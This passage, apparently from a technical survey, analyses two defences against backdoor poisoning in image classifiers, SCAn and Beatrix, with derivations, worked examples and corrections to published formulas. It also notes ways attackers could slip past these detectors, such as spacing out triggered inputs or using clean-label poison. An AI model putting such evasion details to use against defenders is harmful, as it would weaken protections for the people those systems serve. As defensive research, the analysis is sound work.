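Tang and colleagues used 10% of each dataset as clean data by default, which is 3,921 images for GTSRB and about 128,000 for ILSVRC2012, a set of 1.28 million photographs of general objects. They then tried smaller clean sets, with 2% poisoned samples and 1% cover samples in the training data, and found that 0.3% was still enough to distinguish the target class from the others. When they compared their method with other defences, they used 1,000 clean images for both GTSRB and CIFAR-10.

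The 0.3% result can be consistent with the table, even though 118 GTSRB images would leave most directions unmeasured. The table assumes equal variance in every direction, but the variance of real feature vectors is often concentrated in fewer directions, which a small sample can measure well. A small sample can also be enough if the poisoned images differ strongly in a direction that it covers. The description of SCAn includes no regularization step, so anyone repeating the test with so few images has to choose one.

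Later results suggest that 0.3% is not a safe general rule. Yang and colleagues gave SCAn 30 clean images per class. On CIFAR-10, where this was 0.6% of the dataset, SCAn failed to identify the poisoned class in seven of twelve attacks, including TaCT. CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet have 100 and 200 classes, so SCAn had 3,000 and 6,000 clean images. It failed in three of nine attacks on each, again including TaCT, compared with five of the same nine on CIFAR-10. More clean images and more classes would be expected to improve detection, but the poisoning rates also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

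SCAn also needs more clean data when an attack targets several classes at once. With clean data equal to 1% of the training set, it began to miss infected classes when the attacker used eight or more triggers, each with its own target class. Detecting an attack on 21 of the 43 GTSRB classes required clean data equal to 18% of the training set, or about 7,000 images.

Tang and colleagues also put contaminated images into the clean set, at between 1% and 25% of each class. SCAn remained effective up to 17%. A simple calculation shows how contamination weakens the test. Suppose the variance in some direction is 1 and the trigger shifts an image by 4. If 17% of the reference images in every class carry the trigger, the estimated variance rises to

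$$1 + 0.17 \times 0.83 \times 4^2 = 3.26.$$

The shift is then only 2.2 times the estimated spread, instead of 4 times, but a large group of poisoned images could still stand out.

Contamination in a single class does much less harm, because SCAn pools the variation of all classes. If 30% of one class's reference images carried the trigger, the variance within that class would rise from 1 to 4.36, but the average over 43 classes of equal size would rise only to 1.08, and the average over CIFAR-10's ten classes to 1.34. A few missed poisoned images in the clean set are therefore unlikely to defeat the test, especially with many classes.

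### Where a shared variation is plausible

Tang and colleagues base the universal variation assumption on face recognition, where anyone can smile, turn their head or stand in poor light. They consider it valid for traffic signs too. All signs are flat, rigid objects, and a camera in a moving car photographs them from similar angles and in similar weather. A speed-limit sign and a stop sign should therefore vary in much the same way.

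Even in these tasks, some classes vary more than others. The mixed "warning sign" class described earlier would vary more than a class with a single design. In MegaFace, Tang and colleagues found that classes with both baby and adult photographs of the same person had higher SCAn scores than other clean classes, though still well below those of infected classes. Normality is also a concern. Wang and Tang, in *Bayesian Face Recognition Based on Gaussian Mixture Models*, and Lu and Tang (2014) argue that a single normal distribution can't describe large changes in pose and lighting.

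The assumption that all classes have the same variation is more doubtful for general objects. Cats curl up, stretch and hide behind furniture, while lorries keep their shape, so there is little reason to expect the two classes to vary in the same way. The assumption is also doubtful for medical images, because healthy lungs may look more alike than lungs with different patterns of disease. A network might reduce these differences as it learns to group images by class, but ordinary training does not guarantee that the remaining variation is equal.

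Unequal variation between classes can cause both false alarms and missed detections. If a clean class has four times the variance that $S_\varepsilon$ predicts, splitting it into two groups reduces the squared distances about four times as much as in an ordinary class, so the class may look poisoned. A class with unusually little variation can hide a small poisoned group, because SCAn measures the gap between the groups against a spread that is too large. Tang and colleagues still found that the target class stood out clearly on ILSVRC2012, so the assumption of equal variation doesn't have to hold exactly for the test to work.

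Before running the test, a defender can use the clean set to check the assumption that all classes share the same variation. For each class, they can estimate $S_\varepsilon$ from the other classes and calculate the average squared Mahalanobis distance of the class's images from their own mean. If the assumption holds, the averages should be similar for all classes with the same number of images. With only 30 images per class, this check works best in a small number of directions. It can reveal a class with too much or too little overall spread, but two classes can have the same average while varying in different directions, so comparing the variances in each direction is also useful.

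## Testing each class for a mixture of two groups

After estimating $S_\mu$ and $S_\varepsilon$ from clean images, SCAn tests each class in the training set by comparing two hypotheses. Under $H_0$, all the feature vectors in the class come from one normal distribution. Under $H_1$, they come from two normal distributions with different means, one for the class's own images and one for the planted images. Both hypotheses use the estimated $S_\varepsilon$ as the covariance, so to fit $H_1$, SCAn only has to find the two means and assign each image to one of them.

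### Splitting the class

The defender doesn't know which images are poisoned, so Tang and colleagues start from a random split and improve it:

1. Assign each image in the class to group 1 or group 2 at random.
2. Estimate the group means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ with the shrinkage formula from the clean-data step, using the size of the group as $m$.
3. Compute the separating direction $v = S_\varepsilon^{-1}(\mu_1-\mu_2)$.
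4. Compute $v^T r$ for each image and compare it with the value halfway between the two means, $t = \tfrac12 v^T(\mu_1+\mu_2)$. Put images on the same side as $\mu_1$ in group 1 and the others in group 2.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the groups stop changing.

The direction in step 3 comes from linear discriminant analysis, a standard method for separating labelled groups. This direction maximizes the gap between the projected means relative to the spread within the groups. In the earlier two-entry example, brightness had a variance of 25 and the other entry a variance of 1. If the means of two random groups differ by 1 in both entries, then $v = (0.04, 1)$, so a unit of brightness counts 1/25 as much as a unit of the other entry.

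Tang and colleagues print the inequality in step 4 the wrong way round, with group 1 receiving the images for which $v^T r < t$. An image exactly at $\mu_1$ shows the error:

$$v^T\mu_1 - t = \tfrac12(\mu_1-\mu_2)^T S_\varepsilon^{-1}(\mu_1-\mu_2) > 0.$$

The printed rule would put this image in group 2. The rule still divides the class in the same place, but it swaps the two groups' labels in every round, so a program that runs until the labels stop changing would never finish. A program that stopped after a fixed number of rounds without re-estimating the means would measure each image's distance from the wrong mean. The correct rule assigns images with $v^T r > t$ to group 1.

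With this correction, expanding the squares shows that step 4 puts each image in the group whose mean is nearer in Mahalanobis distance:

$$(r-\mu_1)^T S_\varepsilon^{-1}(r-\mu_1) < (r-\mu_2)^T S_\varepsilon^{-1}(r-\mu_2) \iff v^T r > t.$$

Apart from shrinking the means, the procedure is therefore 2-means clustering after whitening with the clean covariance. Activation clustering also uses 2-means, but it has no clean covariance for identifying which differences are ordinary within a class.

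Shrinkage matters mainly for small groups and in directions where classes hardly differ, so SCAn could overlook a shift in those directions. The shrunken mean minimizes the group's squared distances plus a penalty, $\mu^T S_\mu^{-1}\mu$. No round can increase this total, so the procedure eventually stops, as ordinary 2-means does, though it may stop at a poor split.

### The score of a split

SCAn scores the class by twice the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. Because both hypotheses use the same covariance, the other terms cancel and only squared distances remain:

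$$J = \sum_{r}\Big[(r-\mu_0)^T S_\varepsilon^{-1}(r-\mu_0) - (r-\mu_{c(r)})^T S_\varepsilon^{-1}(r-\mu_{c(r)})\Big].$$

Here $\mu_0$ is the mean of the whole class and $c(r)$ is the group containing the image. $J$ is how much the total squared Mahalanobis distance falls when the class has two centres instead of one.

For a correct split, Ma and colleagues derive a simple formula. Suppose the class contains $n_1$ clean and $n_2$ poisoned images, $N$ in total, and $D$ is the Mahalanobis distance between the two group means. Ignoring shrinkage, the class mean is

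$$\mu_0 = \frac{n_1}{N}\mu_1 + \frac{n_2}{N}\mu_2.$$

It therefore lies $(n_2/N)D$ from the clean mean and $(n_1/N)D$ from the poisoned mean. Within each group, deviations from the group mean add up to zero. Measuring from the class mean instead therefore adds the squared distance between the two centres once for every image. Summing over both groups gives

$$J = n_1\left(\frac{n_2}{N}\right)^2 D^2 + n_2\left(\frac{n_1}{N}\right)^2 D^2 = \frac{n_1 n_2}{N}\,D^2.$$

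One intermediate line in the derivation by Ma and colleagues has a plus sign where a minus belongs, but their result is correct.

Doubling the distance between the groups quadruples $J$. In a class with 950 clean images, $J$ at first grows almost in proportion to the number of poisoned images, then levels off towards $950D^2$. It is $9.9D^2$ with 10 poisoned images, $47.5D^2$ with 50, $165D^2$ with 200 and $475D^2$ with 950. SCAn therefore gives a high score to a half-poisoned class, the case in which both older tests failed in Tamang's CIFAR-10 experiment.

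### A worked example with 50 poisoned images

Suppose a class has 950 clean images and 50 poisoned ones, and each feature vector has a single entry. The clean values have mean 0, the poisoned values have mean $D$, and both have variance 1. Setting $D = 4$ gives the second entry of the earlier brightness example. The table shows where the procedure settles from a random start, using the expected number of images on each side of the boundary. The suspect group is the smaller of the two groups the procedure finds.

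| Distance $D$ | Final boundary | Images in suspect group | Clean images among them | $J$ | $J$ of the correct split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No poison, 1,000 clean images | 0 | 500 | 500 | 637 | – |
| 4 | 0.61 | 307 | 257 | 965 | 760 |
| 5 | 2.28 | 61 | 11 | 1,213 | 1,188 |
| 6 | 2.96 | 51 | 1 | 1,715 | 1,710 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 50 | 0 | 4,750 | 4,750 |

The first row shows that even a clean class scores above zero. *Statistical Significance of Clustering using Soft Thresholding* (2013) derives the best division of a normal distribution into two groups, which reduces the average squared distance by $2/\pi$ times the variance in the most variable direction. That variance is 1 here, so a clean class has $J = 2N/\pi$, or about 637.

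At $D = 10$, the split is correct. At $D = 4$, the suspect group contains all 50 poisoned images but also 257 clean ones. The group means are −0.45 and 1.67, which puts the boundary at 0.61, well inside the clean distribution. A better search wouldn't help, because the correct split would score 760, compared with 965 for this one.

Even starting from the true labels would give the same result. The first boundary would be 2, halfway between the true means, and 22 clean images would lie beyond it. Adding them to the poisoned group lowers its mean, which moves the boundary to 1.74 and brings in more clean images. This continues until the boundary reaches 0.61. *Powerful Significance Testing for Unbalanced Clusters* (2023) shows the same weakness in an example where k-means, run with either two or three clusters, does not select a small, clearly separate cluster.

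A defender can therefore correctly flag a class as poisoned but do poorly at identifying which samples are poisoned. Random variation gives the scores of clean classes of this size a standard deviation of about 30, so a score of 965 is far above what a clean class would produce, and the defender would be right to flag the class. But deleting the suspect group would remove 27% of the class's clean images, and 84% of the deleted images would be clean.

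The direction SCAn finds is more useful here than the groups it forms. If the defender ranks the images by their position along that direction and deletes the 75 at the suspect end, about 49 of them will be poisoned and 26 clean. To choose how many to delete, the defender needs an estimate of how many images the attacker planted.

Another remedy is to account for the sizes of the groups. The halfway boundary treats an image as equally likely to come from either group, although clean images outnumber poisoned ones 19 to 1. With the true means and shares, the best boundary is

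$$\frac{D}{2} + \frac{\ln 19}{D} = 2.74,$$

and the suspect group contains about 45 poisoned images and 3 clean ones. In practice, the defender would have to estimate the shares together with the means.

The result at $D = 5$ is less certain than it appears in the table. The boundary moves slowly from the centre of the class to 2.28, so random variation in a real sample could stop it early.

The search can also fail when the groups are far apart but very few images are poisoned. With 10 poisoned images out of 1,000 and $D = 10$, the correct split has a score of 990 and is stable once found. But a random split starts with both means near the centre of the class, and the boundary then settles at 0.32, with 381 images in the suspect group and a score of 811. New random starts don't help in this example because they all begin near the same place, but starting with the most extreme images as one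 group leads to the correct split. With 20 poisoned images, a random start is enough to find it.

Longer feature vectors make the test harder, because the procedure has more directions in which to find an accidental split. By the Marchenko–Pastur law used earlier, 1,000 clean images with 512 entries will have a direction whose sample variance is about 2.9, even if the true variance is 1 in every direction. Splitting the class along that direction gives a score of at least 1,870. A shift of 4 would be almost impossible to distinguish from this clean score, while at $D = 10$ the correct split would still stand out, with a score of about 5,260. If the defender first reduces the vectors to 50 entries, the clean score falls to roughly 950. This is another reason to reduce the number of entries, provided the reduction keeps the direction of the shift.

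### Why J does not follow a chi-squared distribution

Tang and colleagues cite Wilks' theorem to convert $J$ into a measure of significance. The theorem applies to many tests that compare a simple model with a larger model containing it. If the simple model is true and the sample is large, twice the log-likelihood ratio approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with $k$ degrees of freedom, where $k$ is the number of extra parameters in the larger model.

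This would be reasonable if the defender chose the groups without looking at the feature vectors. In a clean class, $J$ would then follow a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per entry, apart from the effect of shrinkage, so its average would be 1 in the one-entry example. SCAn instead searches for the split that makes the groups as different as possible, which raises the score to about 637.

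Even a proper test of one normal distribution against a mixture of two does not meet the conditions of Wilks' theorem. Consider the mixture

$$(1-p)\,N(0,1) + p\,N(t,1).$$

The mixture becomes a single normal distribution if $p = 0$, for any $t$, or if $t = 0$, for any $p$. *Likelihood Asymptotics in Nonregular Settings* (2022) classifies this as an indeterminate parameter problem. Wilks' theorem relies on the log-likelihood having a roughly quadratic peak around one true set of parameter values, but here infinitely many sets describe the same distribution. The value $p = 0$ is also at the edge of the permitted range of $p$, which violates another condition of the theorem.

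Statisticians noticed the problem in 1971. *On universal inference in Gaussian mixture models* (Shi and Drton, 2024) traces the later work. Hartigan conjectured in 1985 that the likelihood ratio grows without limit, at the rate of $\log\log n$, as the sample size $n$ increases, and Liu and Shao completed the proof in 2004. A chi-squared distribution would not change with sample size.

$\log\log n$ grows very slowly, from 1.9 for a thousand images to 2.6 for a million, so this growth can't explain a score of 637. The larger problem is that $J$ isn't the likelihood ratio of a mixture. A mixture likelihood multiplies each group's density by its share of the class, which penalizes dividing the images. SCAn leaves out the shares and assigns each image entirely to the group that fits it better.

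Including the shares lowers $J$ by $2N\ln 2 = 1{,}386$ for a clean class divided into equal halves, to about −749. At $D = 4$, the correct split falls from 760 to 363 and the split with 307 suspects falls from 965 to −269, so the correct split would then score higher. A defender who wants a list of poisoned samples therefore has good reason to include the shares in both the score and the boundary.

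### Comparing the classes with one another

SCAn first standardizes $J$ as though it followed a chi-squared distribution, and then compares each class with the median class:

$$\bar J_t = \frac{J_t-k}{\sqrt{2k}}, \qquad J_t^* = \frac{|\bar J_t - \text{median}(\bar J)|}{1.4826\,\text{MAD}(\bar J)}.$$

Tang and colleagues flag a class if $J_t^*$ exceeds $e^2$, or about 7.39. If $k$ is the same for every class, the subtraction and the division cancel in the second formula, so using $J$ directly would give the same $J^*$. The mistaken use of Wilks' theorem therefore doesn't change which classes SCAn flags.

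It does undermine the confidence level of above $1-10^{-9}$ that Tang and colleagues attach to the cut-off. That level holds only if the scores of clean classes are normally distributed around their median. The decision therefore comes from comparing classes, and the reliability of that comparison depends on how much clean classes differ from one another.

In an example with 43 classes of 1,000 images each, one class is poisoned at $D = 4$. If the clean classes differ only by chance, $J^*$ for the poisoned class is about $(965-637)/30 \approx 11$, and SCAn flags it. If the true variances of the classes also differ, with a standard deviation of 10%, the standard deviation of the clean scores rises from 30 to about 70. $J^*$ for the poisoned class then falls to 4.7, and SCAn does not flag it. With the same variation, $J^*$ would be about 58 at $D = 10$.

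The comparison needs enough classes, and most of them must be clean. With only two classes, both scores are equally far from the median, so $J^*$ is always $1/1.4826$, or about 0.67, and can never reach the cut-off. Tang and colleagues instead compared the $J$ scores directly when they tested an attack on a classifier for dogs and fish. The attacker had added 70 altered dog pictures, with feature vectors close to those of fish, to the dog class. The dog class had a far higher score.

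Because the formula takes an absolute value, SCAn would also flag a class whose score is unusually low, although poison raises the score. A defender should check the sign of the difference before treating a flagged class as poisoned.

$J$ also grows with class size. In the one-entry example, a clean class scores about 159 with 250 images and 1,273 with 2,000. The clean 2,000-image class scores higher than the 1,000-image class poisoned at $D = 4$. Dividing $J$ by the number of images gives about 0.64 for a clean class of any size. For a correctly split poisoned class, the result is $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)D^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share.

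The published formula doesn't include this division. BackdoorBench, a public collection of backdoor attacks and defences, contains another version of SCAn. Its documentation page, *detection_pretrain.scan*, lists the likelihood-ratio test as a step but doesn't mention dividing by class size. A defender can check any implementation by scoring a clean class, then scoring it again with every image duplicated, starting from the same split. The score will roughly double if the program doesn't divide by class size and hardly change if it does.

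When feature vectors are long, dividing the score by the number of images doesn't make classes of different sizes fully comparable, because accidental splits are easier to find in small classes. With 512-entry vectors, a clean class of 250 images scores at least 3.8 per image, while the minimum for a clean class of 2,000 images is 1.4.

### Thresholds that do not depend on other classes

Simulation can provide a baseline for each class size. SigClust, a method for testing whether clusters are real, compares the strength of a 2-means split with splits of simulated data from a single normal distribution. It then calculates a p-value or a z-score, as *Powerful Significance Testing for Unbalanced Clusters* describes. A defender could adapt this to SCAn by repeatedly drawing as many vectors as the class has images from a normal distribution with covariance $S_\varepsilon$, and splitting them with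 the program used on the real class. The results would show what $J$ to expect from a clean class of that size, including the effect of long feature vectors. They would be misleading if the class varied more than $S_\varepsilon$ predicts.

The defender can also use universal inference, which Wasserman, Ramdas and Balakrishnan introduced in 2020. The defender fits the mixture to one half of the images and calculates its likelihood on the other half, where a chance grouping in the first half gives no advantage. This likelihood is then compared with that of the single normal distribution that best fits the second half. If the class is clean, twice the log-likelihood ratio exceeds $-2\ln\alpha$ with probability at most $\alpha$, at any sample size. For 43 classes and a 1% overall chance of a false alarm, the threshold would be 16.7.

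In the one-entry example with $D = 4$, this ratio would be about 200. The calculation must use a mixture likelihood with group shares, because SCAn's version would still favour two groups on the second half. With long feature vectors, the defender could estimate the direction from the first half and test only the projections of the second half onto it. A poor estimate of the direction would make poison harder to find but would not cause more false alarms.

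Shi and Drton prove that, even though the method splits the data, in a one-dimensional mixture it can detect differences that shrink at the rate $(n^{-1}\log\log n)^{1/2}$, the same rate as with the ordinary likelihood-ratio test.

*Hypothesis test for normal mixture models* (2009) develops the EM-test, which also handles the case where the two groups share an unknown variance. A defender could apply it to projections without relying on an estimate of their spread from clean data. Tang and colleagues use none of these alternatives. All three still assume that the features of a clean class are normally distributed, so a defender would still need to check that assumption.

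### Testing inputs one at a time

Tang and colleagues also adapt SCAn to check inputs as they reach a deployed model. The defender first estimates the covariances and builds the two-group model for each class from clean images. For every new image, SCAn then does the following:

1. Add the image's feature vector to the class that the model predicts.
2. Update the split of that class and calculate its $J^*$.
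3. Flag the image if $J^*$ exceeds $e^2$ and the image belongs to the group with fewer of the known clean images.

In their test, the defender had 1,000 clean images, and half of the 4,000 incoming images carried a trigger. When SCAn was set to catch 95% of the images from TaCT, a source-specific attack, it wrongly flagged 0.32% of clean images on GTSRB and 0.47% on CIFAR-10. When it was set to catch 99.5% of the attack images, it wrongly flagged 1.82% of clean images on GTSRB and 0.75% on CIFAR-10.

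The error rate in the target class can be higher than these averages. If the 43 GTSRB classes receive equal numbers of clean images and all the false alarms fall in the target class, an overall false-alarm rate of 0.32% means that SCAn rejects about 14% of the clean images in that class. In the $D = 4$ example, once SCAn has flagged the class, it would reject every new image beyond the boundary, including 27% of the clean ones.

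SCAn is likely to miss the first triggered images because it can only recognize them as a group. Tang and colleagues estimate that it needs about 50 of them before it can reliably detect more. Ma and colleagues consider this a severe drawback for security systems, since an attacker could pass an authentication check dozens of times before being caught.

The delay follows from the formula for $J$. On GTSRB, 1,000 clean images average 23 per class. If no other clean images have arrived, a correctly separated poisoned group contributes $0.96D^2$ to $J$ with one triggered image, $7.0D^2$ with ten and $15.8D^2$ with fifty.

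The test also used far more triggered images than a real system would probably receive. Suppose one image in 10,000 carries a trigger. By the time 50 triggered images have arrived, the model has processed 500,000 images, or about 11,600 per GTSRB class. In the one-entry example, separating the 50 triggered images at $D = 10$ would give a score of about 5,000, while an ordinary split of the clean images would give about 7,400. SCAn would then choose the ordinary split and miss the attack. Keeping only recent images would limit the size of the clean group, but an attacker could space out the triggered images so that few are in memory at once.

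## Scoring single samples with Gram matrices

Beatrix scores each image separately by comparing it with clean images of the class the model predicts. If the model classifies a stop sign with a trigger sticker as a speed-limit sign, Beatrix compares the image with clean images of speed-limit signs. In principle, it can therefore flag the first triggered image that arrives, whereas SCAn recognizes triggered images only as a group.

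Beatrix can also use more detailed features than SCAn. A convolutional layer applies a set of filters, or channels, at every position in the image, and each channel's grid of activations is a feature map. The small ResNet-18 networks commonly trained on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB end with 512 feature maps of 4 × 4 positions. The network then averages each map to a single number, a step called pooling, and passes the 512 averages to the output layer as the feature vector. Pooling discards information about whether a channel responded weakly everywhere or strongly in one place, and whether two channels responded in the same place.

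### From feature maps to a list of numbers

Ma and colleagues summarize the feature maps of an image in the following steps:

1. Run the image through the model and write the activations of the chosen layer as a table $v$, with a row for each of the $n$ channels and a column for each position.
2. Raise every activation to the power $p$.
3. For each pair of channels, multiply their values at each position and add up the products over all positions.
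4. Take the $p$-th root of each sum.
5. Keep the diagonal of the resulting matrix and the entries above it. The entries below are copies, because the order of the two channels doesn't matter.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for each order $p$ from 1 to $P$, and join the results into one long vector.

Steps 2 to 4 give the $p$-th order Gram matrix:

$$G^p_{ij} = \Big(\sum_k v_{ik}^p\, v_{jk}^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

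At $p = 1$, this is the ordinary Gram matrix. With 512 channels, each order has $512 \times 513/2 = 131{,}328$ distinct entries, so with $P = 4$ the vector has 525,312. The size grows with the square of the number of channels, so a layer with 2,048 channels would give about 8.4 million. The user also has to choose the layer. BackdoorBench's *detection_pretrain.beatrix*, which documents another implementation, lists this choice as a setting.

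### Style transfer and unfamiliar inputs

Style transfer, which redraws one image in the style of another, describes style with Gram matrices, a method taken from earlier work on textures. In *A Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style*, Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015) redrew a photograph of a riverfront in the style of well-known paintings. For each painting, they searched for an image whose activations matched the photograph's and whose Gram matrices matched the painting's. Gram matrices capture colours and local textures but not the overall arrangement, because adding over positions discards where each product came from. Moving a sticker from one corner of a sign to another should therefore change the Gram matrix little.

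Sastry and Oore (2020), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples with Gram Matrices*, introduced the higher orders to detect inputs that belong to none of the classes a model was trained on, such as a photograph of a house number given to a classifier of animals and vehicles. Their detector records the lowest and highest value of each Gram entry among the training images of each class, then adds up how far a new image's entries fall outside these ranges. The $p$-th root in step 4 keeps the orders on a similar scale.

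The detector works best on inputs that look very different from the training data. Sastry and Oore (2019) report in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples with In-distribution Examples and Gram Matrices*, an earlier version of the paper, that it caught 97.6% of house-number photographs given to a CIFAR-10 network while accepting 95% of CIFAR-10 images. It did poorly on CIFAR-100, whose photographs resemble those of CIFAR-10. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)* (2024) reports weaker results. With CIFAR-10 as the training data, the detector's AUROC was 0.53 on similar images, which is close to guessing, and 0.70 on very different ones. In *ICONIC-444* (2026), a benchmark of 3.1 million images, it was one of only two methods that handled extreme and synthetic outliers effectively. The paper suggests that higher-order statistics helped the detector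 in the strictest setting.

A stop sign with a sticker on it is still a traffic sign, so these results alone give little reason to expect the method to find triggers. However, unlike an unfamiliar photograph, a backdoored image contains a trigger that the network has learned to respond to strongly, and the rest of the image usually belongs to a different class from the one the model predicts.

### An example with two channels

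Suppose a layer has two channels and two positions. In image A, the channels have activations (3, 1) and (1, 3), so each responds strongly where the other responds weakly. In image B, both channels have activations (3, 1). Every channel averages 2, so the two images have identical pooled features and SCAn could not distinguish them.

The Gram entry for the pair of channels does distinguish the two images. At order 1, it is $3 \times 1 + 1 \times 3 = 6$ for image A and $3 \times 3 + 1 \times 1 = 10$ for image B. At order 2, the sums are $9 \times 1 + 1 \times 9 = 18$ and $9 \times 9 + 1 \times 1 = 82$, and their square roots are about 4.24 and 9.06.

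| Order | Image A | Image B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 10 |
| 2 | 4.24 | 9.06 |
| 3 | 3.78 | 9.00 |
| 4 | 3.57 | 9.00 |

The diagonal entries, which involve only one channel each, are the same in both images. As the order rises, each entry approaches the largest product at any single position. For the off-diagonal entries, this product is 3 in image A and 9 in image B. Entries at high orders therefore depend mostly on the strongest response in the image, while those at low orders also depend on many weak ones.

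This matters for small triggers. Suppose a channel has an activation of 1 at all 16 positions of a 4 × 4 map, and a sticker raises the activation at one position to 3. The table shows how much the channel's average and its diagonal Gram entries change.

| Quantity | Without sticker | With sticker | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average activation | 1 | 1.125 | 12.5% |
| Gram entry, order 1 | 16 | 24 | 50% |
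| Gram entry, order 2 | 4 | 9.80 | 145% |
| Gram entry, order 3 | 2.52 | 9.06 | 260% |
| Gram entry, order 4 | 2 | 9.00 | 350% |

The higher orders help only if clean images of the class rarely produce such a peak. A reflection or a dead leaf on a sign could also cause one, and the higher orders would amplify that peak just as much.

### Why higher orders add nothing to pooled features

After pooling, each channel has only one value, so the sum in the formula has only one term. For two non-negative activations $a$ and $b$,

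$$(a^p b^p)^{1/p} = ab$$

at every order. The 525,312 numbers then consist of four identical copies of 131,328 products. Because the Beatrix score is an average over all entries, it is the same for $P = 4$ as for $P = 1$. The products also contain nothing new about the image, since the diagonal entries are the squares of the 512 activations and determine all the others.

To benefit from the higher orders, a defender therefore has to use a layer that comes before pooling. Earlier layers have larger feature maps, so the orders can differ more. Sastry and Oore found earlier layers much more informative for detecting unfamiliar inputs, though a layer that works well for detecting house numbers may not be the best for detecting triggers.

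Beatrix doesn't always need the higher orders. Ma and colleagues applied it to the feature vectors of two pre-trained image encoders with backdoors, and it separated clean from triggered inputs almost perfectly. These vectors have one value per feature, so the higher orders can hardly have contributed.

When activations can be negative, even orders lose the sign of their product. If $a = -2$ and $b = 3$, the result is −6 at odd orders and 6 at even ones. At odd orders the sum can be negative, and many programs return an error value for a fractional power of a negative number. Taking the root of the absolute value and then restoring the sign avoids this error.

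### Differences in covariance as well as in mean

Ma and colleagues justify the use of Gram matrices with a short calculation. Let $x$ be a random feature vector with mean $\mu$ and covariance $S$, and write $x = \mu + e$, where $e$ has mean zero. Then

$$E[xx^T] = \mu\mu^T + \mu E[e]^T + E[e]\mu^T + E[ee^T] = \mu\mu^T + S.$$

The two middle terms vanish because $E[e] = 0$. If clean images have mean $\mu_1$ and covariance $S_1$, and triggered images have $\mu_2$ and $S_2$, the difference between their expected Gram matrices is

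$$\mu_1\mu_1^T - \mu_2\mu_2^T + S_1 - S_2.$$

SCAn tests only for a difference in means, so it detects nothing if the means are equal, but the expected Gram matrices still differ if the covariances do. The same calculation applies to the activations raised to the power $p$, so each order compares the means and covariances of a different power of the activations.

We can apply the formula to the two-channel example by treating the two positions as the random samples. Each channel has a mean of 2 in both images. The covariance between the channels is −1 in image A and 1 in image B. Adding the square of the mean and multiplying by the number of positions gives $2 \times (4 - 1) = 6$ for image A and $2 \times (4 + 1) = 10$ for image B, as before.

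However, a difference in means can cancel a difference in covariances in a Gram matrix. A channel with mean 2 and variance 1 has an expected square of 5, and so does a channel with mean 1 and variance 4. *Neural Style Transfer* (2017), a review of the field, reports that activations with quite different means and variances can share a Gram matrix, and that this makes style transfer results unstable. Higher orders can distinguish activations that match at order 1. The activations (3, 1) and (√10, 0) both give a diagonal entry of 10 at order 1, but at order 2 the entries are 9.06 and 10.

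*Style is a Distribution of Features* (2020) points out that reversing the sign of every activation also leaves the first-order Gram matrix unchanged. Most image classifiers have layers that set negative activations to zero, and this reversal can't happen in those layers.

A larger problem with this argument is that the formula describes averages over many images, whereas Beatrix scores each image separately. Suppose a pooled feature has a mean of 10 in both groups, with a standard deviation of 2 among clean images and 0.5 among triggered ones. The expected squares differ (104 and 100.25), but almost every triggered image has a value that is also normal for a clean image, so no score for single images could detect the change. The argument is stronger before pooling, because each image has several positions and its Gram matrix reflects how its own channels vary together across them.

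Whether the Gram entries of clean and triggered images differ therefore depends on the attack. *Checkerboard* (2026) describes a clean-label attack whose poisoned samples largely overlapped with clean ones on CIFAR-10. The target class had an anomaly index of 1.30, far below the cut-off of 7.39.

The Gram matrix is also related to the kernel test that Beatrix uses to judge whole classes. Li, Wang and colleagues (2017) prove in *Demystifying Neural Style Transfer* that matching Gram matrices is equivalent to minimizing one version of the distance that the test is based on.

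### The deviation score

For each class and each of the 525,312 entries, Ma and colleagues calculate the median and the MAD over the clean reference images. They treat any value within 10 MADs of the median as normal:

$$\text{min} = \text{median} - 10\,\text{MAD}, \qquad \text{max} = \text{median} + 10\,\text{MAD}.$$

The deviation of a value $s$ is zero inside this range. Outside it, the deviation is the relative distance to the nearer limit:

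$$\delta = \frac{\text{min} - s}{\text{min}} \ \text{ if } s < \text{min}, \qquad \delta = \frac{s - \text{max}}{\text{max}} \ \text{ if } s > \text{max}.$$

The image's score is the average deviation over all entries.

If an entry has a median of 10 and a MAD of 0.2, its normal range is 8 to 12. A value of 6 has a deviation of $(8-6)/8 = 0.25$, and a value of 14 has a deviation of $(14-12)/12 \approx 0.17$.

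The range is so wide that fewer than one in ten billion normally distributed values would fall outside it, since 10 MADs are about 6.7 standard deviations. When a clean image scores above zero, it is probably because real Gram entries have more extreme values than a normal distribution, and because a small reference set gives imprecise medians and MADs.

In many entries, only unusually high values count. If the MAD is more than a tenth of the median, the lower limit is negative, and an entry built from non-negative activations can't fall below it. For a normally distributed entry, this happens when the standard deviation is more than about 15% of the mean, which is probably common among photographs of the same class. Beatrix is therefore better suited to detecting triggers that activate channels than those that suppress them.

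Someone implementing the score has to handle two special cases:

- **Zero limits:** if a pair of channels is inactive in more than half of the reference images, the median and the MAD are both zero, and any positive value leads to a division by zero. Adding a small constant to the denominator prevents this, but the constant determines how much such entries contribute to the score.
- **Negative limits:** if activations can be negative, the limits can be too, and the formula printed by Ma and colleagues then gives a negative deviation to a value outside the range. Sastry and Oore divide by the absolute value of the limit, which solves the problem.

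Beatrix treats each Gram entry separately. A Mahalanobis distance would account for relationships between entries, but the covariance matrix for 525,312 entries has about 138 billion distinct values, and 30 images per class are too few to determine them. Ma and colleagues consider it sufficient that the Gram entries already describe relationships between pairs of channels.

Averaging dilutes the effect of a trigger that changes few channels. A trigger that affects one of 512 channels changes 512 of the 131,328 entries at each order, or 0.4%. Even if each of those entries were twice its upper limit, the score would be only 0.004. That score can still stand out if clean images score close to zero, so the threshold has to be set using the scores of clean images.

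Sastry and Oore reduce computation by adding up each row of the Gram matrix and recording one range per row. With 512 channels and four orders, this leaves 2,048 numbers instead of 525,312, and the shortcut changed their results by less than 0.5%. In the two-channel example, the row sums are 16 and 20, so they still distinguish the images. But an increase in one entry can cancel a decrease in another in the same row, and nobody has shown that the shortcut works equally well for triggers.

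The comparison also requires a single predicted class for each image, but segmentation models assign a class to every pixel. *Poisoning the Pixels* (2026) grouped images by the class that covered the largest area and found Beatrix ineffective against backdoors in such models.

### Setting the threshold

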